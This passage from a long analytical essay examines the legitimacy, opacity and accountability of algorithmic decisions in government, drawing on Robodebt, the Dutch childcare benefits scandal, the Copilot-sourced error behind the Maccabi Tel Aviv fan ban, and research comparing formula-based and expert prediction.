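Danaher does not conclude that governments should give these systems up. He counts good outcomes towards legitimacy as well, and an algorithm may find tax evaders whom an understaffed revenue office would miss. He also does not expect human review to remove the threat. Reviewers cannot properly check a system they cannot interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts must take their word, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. People already defer to experts throughout government, but Danaher sees this as a compromise that we should overcome if we can, and that large-scale data mining may make worse.

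*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the violations of public rights and obligations that follow from it. This seems a fair correction, since few citizens understand how a tax office works and most do not think it illegitimate for that reason. The complaint becomes serious when someone cannot use their right to appeal because nobody can tell them the grounds for the decision.

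### Explanations that leave people dependent

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also fears rule by experts and thinks the usual remedies for opacity contribute to such rule. One remedy is the counterfactual explanation. Pamuk imagines a child-protection model whose explanations show parents how to get their child back, for instance by keeping appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question whether moving house had anything to do with the child's safety. The explanations would help them reach their goal but would also give the state more power over how they live. Each parent who complied would also make the model more accurate and therefore harder to reform. Social workers set such conditions too, but parents can argue with them.

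Disclosing how a model works makes people dependent on those who can interpret the disclosure, often the companies that built the system. Allegheny County has been unusually open about its child-welfare model. It published the methods, made much of its data public and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is fair. A commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias, while another team reported that the predictions showed racial disparities and that staff reduced these disparities because they mistrusted the tool. The dispute has stayed mostly among academics. Pamuk objects that county officials have not defended their goals in a forum that the affected families could reach.

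Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole. They would have to explain in ordinary language what they set the system up to achieve, why they chose its targets and accepted its errors, and who gains or loses from it. The justification must be normative, meaning that it defends these choices and doesn't just describe them.

In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of students it flagged. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. From a counterfactual explanation, a student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had not used a certain phrase, but this would mainly teach other students to censor themselves. A list of heavily weighted phrases would not show the public whether the system was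 biased. Pamuk would rather ask how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as training data, and how the government weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

Such a justification can give the public something definite to reject, as it did in Britain when the pandemic led the government to cancel A-level exams. The government used an algorithm to predict pupils' grades, partly from their schools' past results. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. Officials explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution close to past averages. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

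Pamuk uses this case against Lazar, arguing that the algorithm would pass his tests because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. But Lazar also asks whether a system uses appropriate evidence and treats like cases alike, and the algorithm arguably failed both tests when it lowered a strong pupil's grade because of the results of earlier pupils at the same school. Pamuk is right, though, that the public was angry about private schools' advantage over state schools, a political question that no procedural check would have settled.

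The proposal is incomplete, because a student who has lost her visa needs to know which posts the government held against her, and a defence of the whole policy will not tell her. It also still needs experts, since somebody has to calculate who gained and who lost before officials can defend the result. An authority probably owes the public a defence of the system and owes each person the reasons for the decision in their case.

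### Are officials any easier to read?

Human minds are opaque too, and officials rationalise their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems, and worry that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Hill rejects their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, and reduces it to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. The demand may have a psychological explanation. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

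An official who refuses a claim may sincerely cite a missed deadline when the real cause was irritation at the claimant's tone. Lazar replies that legitimacy does not depend on access to private motives. Officials can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they had authority to decide. The claimant can also question the official, and an appeal judge can check whether the deadline had really passed and whether the law allows refusal on that ground. Even a rationalisation limits what the official can do if it must survive these tests. The stated reason also binds the office to some extent, because if the office excuses the next late filer, the first can demand the same treatment.

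This answers the objection for single cases, but reasons are a poor way to find patterns across cases. US disability judges write reasons for their decisions, yet only statistics revealed how widely their approval rates differed. Such patterns are easier to find in a model, because an auditor can run a thousand altered case files through it and cannot do the same with a judge.

If a reason can bind an office regardless of what caused it, then, awkwardly, so can a reason drafted by a language model, provided that an official adopts it. An official who has given a reason can defend it under questioning and apply it to the next claim, but a scoring model will process that claim exactly as before, whatever the letter to the last claimant said. Where an office uses such a model, its stated reasons constrain later decisions only if officials can change the system or depart from its output.

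Even if models and officials were equally opaque, that would not settle the matter, because one model can affect far more people than one official. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence detention decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations. Neither Lazar nor Vredenburgh asks for a faithful account of every internal step, which would be unfair to demand because no official could give one either.

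### Relying on other people's thinking

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira accepts that some systems are beyond anyone's scrutiny, but says that following them need not reduce our agency, our capacity to direct our own actions. We already have what he calls a division of deliberative labour. Patients follow medical advice they could not assess without years of training, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without engaging with its reasoning.

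Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, in which you understand why the guidance is right, from mere conformity, in which you know only what to do. A child who avoids the stove because her parents said so escapes a burn just as surely as one who understands heat. A bank manager can approve sound loans by following a model that nobody can explain. If people acted only on guidance they understood, they would achieve only what they could work out for themselves. Mere conformity lets them achieve more, so he thinks that refusing it means choosing failure.

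The argument depends on the process working, which Ferreira assumes from the start. He admits that people who merely conform to the guidance are badly placed to handle cases it does not cover, or to notice when it is wrong. Some skin-cancer models, for example, learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because malignant lesions are more often photographed with one. Ferreira also excludes activities in which the participants need real understanding, and notes that some scholars count legal judgement among them.

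Public authority raises a more basic difficulty. Unlike the child, the patient and the bank manager, who all follow guidance towards an end of their own, a claimant under investigation for fraud is not following guidance at all. The official relies on the model for part of the deliberation and the claimant bears the result, so the arrangement may extend the official's agency while reducing the claimant's. Ferreira also holds that a division of deliberative labour keeps its standing however closed it is to scrutiny, and gives the example of party officials who use established methods to depose a head of government. These officials do play a part in political decisions, but voters can still demand their reasons and vote against the party at the next election if they give none.

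Ferreira thinks we can hold both the makers and the users of a model to account for its training data, its target and its role in the decision.

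## Who is responsible when an authority relies on a system it does not understand?

The makers and users of a system can answer for it, as Ferreira suggests, only if somebody can establish who they were and what they knew. Establishing this took formal inquiries after scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and England. The systems had little in common. The Australian system divided a year's income by 26, the Dutch system learned from past applications, and in England a police employee ran searches with an AI assistant.

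### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the Robodebt scheme relied on tax records of what they earned in a year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, used software to compare the two and asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or could not produce their old payslips, the software calculated a debt from their average fortnightly earnings. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

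Averaging could turn a correct annual income figure into a large false debt. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in half a year and claimed benefits for the other half. The average, 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500, would count as income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that lets a claimant earn A$100 a fortnight and then removes 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar, her entitlement would fall by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight. DHS would then demand 13 × 200 = A$2,600 that she did not owe. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the royal commission, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that it assumes steady earnings, which people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have. It works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

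This is simple arithmetic, so, as with VA's death-benefit software, the opacity did not come from a complex model. DHS's early letters did not clearly tell recipients that it would average their income. More seriously, officials inside the government hid 2014 legal advice that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. The advice came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 as one that needed no new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials while the departments were preparing that submission, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

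Several people outside DHS could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it in 2017, but Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the investigation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly struck down the use of averaging in individual cases. DHS did not appeal and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so each one had little effect beyond its own case.

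Recipients and campaigners exposed the method, and the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry written by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. Some of those affected had gone without food or taken their own lives.

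Most of the A$1.2 billion settlement that the government agreed to in 2020 consisted of refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

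Individual sanctions have been much lighter. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. It took up the case after its inspector examined how the commissioner had handled a conflict of interest, and in March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who started the scheme and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It referred nobody for prosecution. The headline of Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) quotes one victim, Felicity de Somerville, on that decision. The agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account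 without warning.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims afterwards. Between about 2005 and 2019 it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many as suspected fraudsters, and some families lost their homes. Under its reading of the law, a small error cost a parent the whole allowance, so someone who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the full €10,000.

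From 2013, officials used a model to help decide which applications to check. It learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Parents did not know about the score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application did not know why its score was high.

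The model is the best-known part of the scandal, but it probably did less harm than the repayment rule. It influenced whom officials checked, but the rule required them to take back a whole allowance over a missing signature. Officials also found many parents without the model, by investigating childminding agencies they suspected of fraud. They stopped payments to the agencies' clients, in one case to some 300 families at once.

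Judges could have stopped the full repayments, but the country's highest administrative court upheld them until October 2019. Managers could have acted in 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised that it had wronged the 300 families and should compensate them. They set her advice aside, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. The families' lawyer, two news organisations and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. When parents asked for their files, the tax administration gave some of them almost entirely blacked-out pages.

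In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, civil servants, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law. The junior minister in charge of the tax administration had already resigned. The whole government resigned in January 2021, though the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

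### Copilot and the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council issues the safety certificate for such a match on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, which includes the police and other bodies. On 16 October the group followed the police's recommendation that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. In making that recommendation, West Midlands Police relied heavily on its own account of disorder around a match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam the year before.

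After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October. In the report, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that, according to one interviewee, the sentence came from a Microsoft Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination".

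The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later confirmed this. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, also traced some of the false claims about Amsterdam to Copilot. Not every error in the police report came from AI. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into the river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group.

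Copilot's output seems to have contributed more to the defence of the ban than to the original decision. The invented match first appeared eight days after that decision, so it cannot have caused it. Cooke also found that the spoken briefings the group relied on for its decision were largely accurate. But some false claims had reached the chair in a letter of 10 October, and Cooke thought that the commanders had them in mind when they made their recommendation. He concluded that the force suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

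The advisory group did not know that some of its evidence came from an AI tool, and for a time neither did Guildford. On 1 December he told the MPs that the West Ham error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, since the use of Copilot was unauthorised and staff had not told him. But it criticised him for not finding out.

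Anyone who looked up West Ham's past fixtures could have caught the error. The force also has an intelligence unit to validate such material, but some of the report's contents bypassed it. The MPs thought the advisory group should have challenged the police more firmly, because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Doubts surfaced when *The Sunday Times* put some of the claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them.

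The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford but could not remove him, according to the Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026). Only the elected police and crime commissioner had that power. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reported that Guildford retired the same month and received £57,800. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

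### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

A responsibility gap arises when harm occurs and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He began from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. If an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for how they use it, and if it does not, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its data and may keep changing in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, so society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap.

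Robodebt does not support this argument. Its rule was fixed, and anyone could have worked out beforehand how it would affect someone who worked for half the year. The Dutch model did learn from data, but people chose to include nationality and to demand whole allowances back. Copilot fits Matthias's description better, since nobody could have predicted that it would invent a match against West Ham. But by 2025 it was widely known that language models invent facts. Someone who knows this can see that the output needs checking without foreseeing a particular error, and the police had full control over what they put in their report.

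Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that the debate lumps several problems together. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they describe a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame or punishment for a harm, and a moral accountability gap, in which the people involved cannot explain why they acted as they did. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get such an explanation from an institution. An active responsibility gap exists when designers, managers or users do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

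These distinctions fit the cases better than the idea of a single responsibility gap. A Dutch official who distrusted an application because of its score could not have told a colleague what was wrong with the application, which is a gap in moral accountability. The parents with the blacked-out files faced a gap in public accountability, which even a perfectly readable model would not have closed. In Birmingham the gap was in active responsibility, because several people handled the report but nobody seems to have thought it was their job to check whether the match had taken place. Robodebt shows that citizens can go without an explanation for years even when some officials are clearly culpable.

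### Many hands

Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they used AI. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers add to the problem, because many people build a system and its users can blame the computer.

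The Birmingham ban is a good example. The decision formally belonged to the council. The police and crime commissioner told MPs that the police had not made the decision and that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police had been the main driver of the decision, and the advisory group had relied on them for its facts. The Home Secretary said that she could not override a police risk assessment. Each of these statements is defensible, but on these accounts nobody both made the decision and vouched for the evidence.

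Thompson wanted to ask what each official contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently, rather than blame only the person at the top or everybody equally. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did something like this for Robodebt, drawing on thousands of documents and more than 40 witnesses. But it was asking the narrower question of whether six people had been corrupt at particular times in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

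Two officials' deceptions do not explain more than four years of false debts. Other people designed the letters, received the tribunal's rulings and decided to carry on, and they could have done so without being corrupt. Morrison's case illustrates how individual responsibility can shrink when many people are involved. The commission excused him because his departments had served him badly, but a department cannot feel guilt or go to prison. The news site The Point reported the Australian Greens' complaint that the scheme's "architects" had escaped. To meet that complaint, an inquiry would have to judge neglect and failure to ask questions as well as deliberate deception.

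### The nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public attention focused more on the mistakes the pilots made after the autopilot suddenly disconnected than on how automation had left them with little practice at flying manually.

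The Birmingham staff member fits Elish's description only in part. This person is a junior employee who faces a possible finding of gross misconduct over an error that several more senior people passed on. But Elish had in mind people with very limited control, whereas the staff member allegedly chose to use Copilot and could have looked up the match. The investigation also includes the former chief constable and three senior officers. The comparison will be much stronger if only the staff member is penalised.

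The planned disability budgets in Australia come closer to Elish's idea. An official will sign a computer-generated budget without the power to change it, so their name will be on the decision when a participant complains. The Dutch reviewers were in a similar position in that they received a score without reasons, but the public has mostly blamed their superiors.

In both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, claimants were the first to take the blame for the authority's errors. DHS made people disprove debts with payslips they had often thrown away, and the Dutch authorities treated parents' mistakes as signs of fraud. Elish's theory covers only operators, but claimants had even less control over the system than any official.

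### The case against the gap

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create responsibility gaps. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether anyone is responsible for such a machine depends on practices that people choose, not on how complex the technology is. Developers can decline to release a system they cannot answer for, and an authority can decline to buy it. If they go ahead, they are responsible for taking the risk. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), added that blame is only one part of holding people responsible. Even when nobody deserves blame, we can demand an explanation from someone and expect them to put things right.

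Robodebt strongly supports this position. Bill Browne, who works on democracy and accountability at the Australia Institute think tank, writes in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that human beings decided on the scheme and automated data-matching "made it possible". Without the software, staff would have had to pursue each debt by hand, and could hardly have pursued so many. The technology therefore multiplied the harm but did not obscure who had chosen it.

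There may still be a responsibility gap when nobody has been careless. Suppose a benefits agency tests a fraud model thoroughly, trains its staff and offers quick appeals, but the model still wrongly flags one honest claimant in 1,000. The agency is responsible for having taken that risk, but nobody seems to deserve blame for the harm to this claimant. The same problem arises in medicine when a well-tested drug injures a patient. Danaher (2022) argues that such gaps can be welcome, since they may spare people the moral burden of tragic choices such as rationing scarce treatment.

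Such a gap seems tolerable if the authority explains what happened and compensates the claimant. But it does not excuse any of the three scandals, because lawyers had warned the Australian and Dutch authorities, and checking a fixture list would have revealed the West Midlands error.

### Ethics sinks as design decisions

If gaps depend on people's choices, an authority can try to avoid them. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) set out how in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use "ethics sink" to mean a structure in which responsibility dissipates, and more precisely a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistake a machine for a moral agent, a being that can be responsible for what it does. They argue that organisations create ethics sinks through the systems they buy, the records they keep and the way they divide up work, and that AI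 does not make them inevitable.

Schmitz and Bryson start with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials carry out lawful instructions even when they disagree with them, and in return they bear little blame. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to people who answer to voters. For this to work, everyone in the chain must care about penalties such as losing rank, pay or liberty. Developers can make software respond to incentives, but an operator can remove that response or wipe the software's memory at any moment, so punishing it deters nothing. Schmitz and Bryson argue that switching off a faulty system no more holds it responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. They would treat AI like an office's procedures and files, which extend what officials can do but carry no responsibility of their own.

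They draw three requirements from this:

1. Maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people responsible need room to decide as well as something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has plenty to lose but no such room.
2. Make sure that people can verify the system's output. They need not understand its inner workings. If a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, for example, an official can read both and see whether it picked the right ones.
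3. Introduce AI only where it undermines neither legitimacy nor stewardship. Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out what elected legislators have decided. Stewardship means keeping public institutions stable and capable over the long term, which partly depends on staff with different moral outlooks who will question an instruction or blow the whistle.

The West Midlands case fits this theory best. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes, the force did not know that an employee was using Copilot, and material reached the advisory group without passing through the unit that should have validated it. These are faults in how people organised the work, and preventing them did not require anyone to understand a language model. However, Schmitz and Bryson write mainly about systems that an authority procures and integrates, whereas here an employee used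 the tool without permission. An authority therefore also needs rules on checking and recording sources that work even when managers do not know which tools their staff use.

Robodebt is a harder test because people could easily verify its output, and tribunal members repeatedly did, yet DHS was able to carry on. Somebody must be obliged to act on what verification finds. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge part of this when they write that designing for oversight makes a just distribution of responsibility possible but does not guarantee it. Their legitimacy requirement would have ruled out the scheme, because averaging departed from the statute. The lawyers who said so in 2014 were exercising the independence that stewardship depends on. Nobody at the time mistook the software for a moral agent, so Robodebt was an ethics sink only in the looser sense of a place where responsibility dissipates.

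The Dutch reviewers could compare an application with its supporting documents, but the model fell short on verification because they could not check why it had selected that application. Legitimacy in Schmitz and Bryson's sense would have protected the parents less, because for years the highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. A system can apply a harsh rule faithfully and do great damage even when everyone involved is accountable. Only people willing to say that the rule is wrong can prevent this, so stewardship matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

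Schmitz and Bryson are too optimistic about verification. They hold that people can always evaluate AI in a bureaucracy by its inputs and outputs, as long as both remain legible to them. This is true of a summary or a highlighted passage, but much less so of a risk score, which an official cannot check against the file. Even if somebody could in principle check the output, that would not settle what an official needs in order to exercise control.

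### Blame without punishment, payment without blame

What should happen to the people responsible depends partly on how much they are morally to blame, and that depends on what they knew and intended. Withnell and Wilson deliberately misled other officials, which is far worse than trusting a false search result, even if the result caused a national scandal. The Dutch judges are a different case, because they appear to have believed that the law left them no choice.

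Ministers can be politically accountable without being personally guilty. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned, including ministers who had never dealt with childcare benefits. The commission did not find Morrison corrupt, but that does not settle whether he was a good minister. Ministers answer for failing to ask questions as well as for dishonesty, and it is for parliament and voters to judge them. Those judgements can be lenient or short-lived, as Rutte's return to office suggests.

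An authority can be legally liable even when no individual deserves much blame. This helps victims, who need a defendant able to pay. But the money comes from taxpayers, and the Dutch data protection fine moved €2.75 million from one public body to another. If penalties work because people fear losing something, as Schmitz and Bryson argue, then compensation will do little to change officials' behaviour unless somebody inside the authority also stands to lose something.

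Officials would feel criminal punishment personally, but pursuing it can conflict with finding out what happened. Australia's anti-corruption investigators could compel witnesses to answer questions, which helped victims of Robodebt learn in detail how two officials had misled others about the scheme. In exchange, the law restricts the use of those answers against the witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explained that key admissions were therefore inadmissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt.

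## Should the machine decide where it is more accurate?

Robodebt, the Dutch risk model and the invented West Ham match were all failures, so they are little help in deciding what to do with a system that works well. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple formulas often predict people's behaviour more accurately than trained professionals do. If an authority has such a formula, an official who overrules it may be giving people worse decisions merely so that a human makes them.

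### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an impression. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula derived from past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

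The pattern held as the evidence grew. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal or superior to the expert. In a later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of many studies and calculated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. So the advantage is modest, and in many studies the two performed about equally well. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so an authority with a long queue might prefer it even where it is no more accurate.

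One reason experts lose is that they are inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this "noise", and in *Noise* (2021) they describe a study in which 208 US federal judges each set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average over the same case. Kahneman and his co-authors separate noise from bias, the average error that a group of judges shares:

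mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose officials assess how many hours of care people need. They overestimate by 10 hours on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 hours, so their mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A rule that copied their average habits would overestimate by 10 hours every time, but its mean squared error would be only 10² = 100. The rule would be more accurate because it is consistent, even though it uses no information the officials lack.

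Fixed formulas are consistent, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so an authority has to measure its consistency before relying on it. Even a perfectly consistent rule can be much worse than the officials it replaces if it has a large bias, as income averaging did under Robodebt.

For decades, comparisons of human and machine accuracy covered narrow predictions from tidy data. General-purpose AI has extended them to questions that require research and weighing conflicting evidence. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions about real events. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. It is no longer safe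 to assume that skilled people are more accurate than AI whenever a task needs judgement. Forecasts like these can eventually be checked against a public answer, though, which is not possible for many decisions by public authorities.

### The bail simulation

The best-known evidence about a public decision comes from New York City. When the police arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release them before trial. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues took the records of more than 750,000 defendants and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear. It used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the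 defendant's age, charge and criminal record, but not race.

The model's decisions are hard to compare with the judges' because nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in leniency between judges who receive much the same mix of cases. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge 80. The model then chooses the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released, and the court records contain the outcome for each of them. If eight of the model's 80 miss court and 12 of the strict judge's 80 do, the model has chosen better.

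This method can test the effect of jailing more people but not of releasing more. For the full simulation, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. If judges had jailed the same share of defendants but followed the model's ranking, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. Racial disparities could have shrunk at the same time. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

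Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges themselves would decide. Following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. So when judges departed from their usual practice, they were generally reacting to noise rather than to insight that the records didn't capture.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to react less to dramatic events.

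Taken at face value, this is a strong argument that at least most judges should defer to the machine. A court could in principle record how each judge's overrides turn out and let only the judges who override well continue to do so, although that would be in tension with judicial independence.

But the evidence is less uniform than these two studies suggest. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on criminal risk assessment and find that comparisons between algorithms and people give mixed results. The New York model never decided a real case, and courts mostly use simpler tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

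The usual measure of such tools is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who will miss court than to a randomly chosen defendant who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool at 0.70 would give the higher score to the wrong defendant in three out of ten such pairs.

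Even a modest algorithm can predict better than a person. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that people with no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. In three other datasets, however, algorithms were more accurate than people, especially when participants were no longer told after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback either, so the original experiment probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement.

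### Does accuracy confer authority?

There is also a philosophical argument for ceding judgement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that authorities exist to serve the people subject to them. On his "service conception", one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons they already have by following the first person's directives than by deciding for themselves what to do. For example, a swimmer who cannot read the currents should obey the lifeguard's flag. The flag replaces the swimmer's own estimate of the danger, because averaging the two would lose some of the benefit of the lifeguard's expertise.

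Applied to an official, the argument runs:

1. An official ought to act on the reasons the law supplies, such as releasing defendants who will return to court.
2. The official will do so more reliably by following the model than by assessing each defendant.
3. So the model's output should replace the official's own assessment.

This argument explains what goes wrong in many overrides. A judge who treats the score as one more consideration, and adjusts it by instinct, loses much of the benefit. But premise 2 is true only for the outcome the model predicts, and only for officials who predict it less accurately than the model does. Raz thought that authority varied from person to person and from subject to subject, so the algorithm would not bind the 10% of judges whose overrides improved on it.

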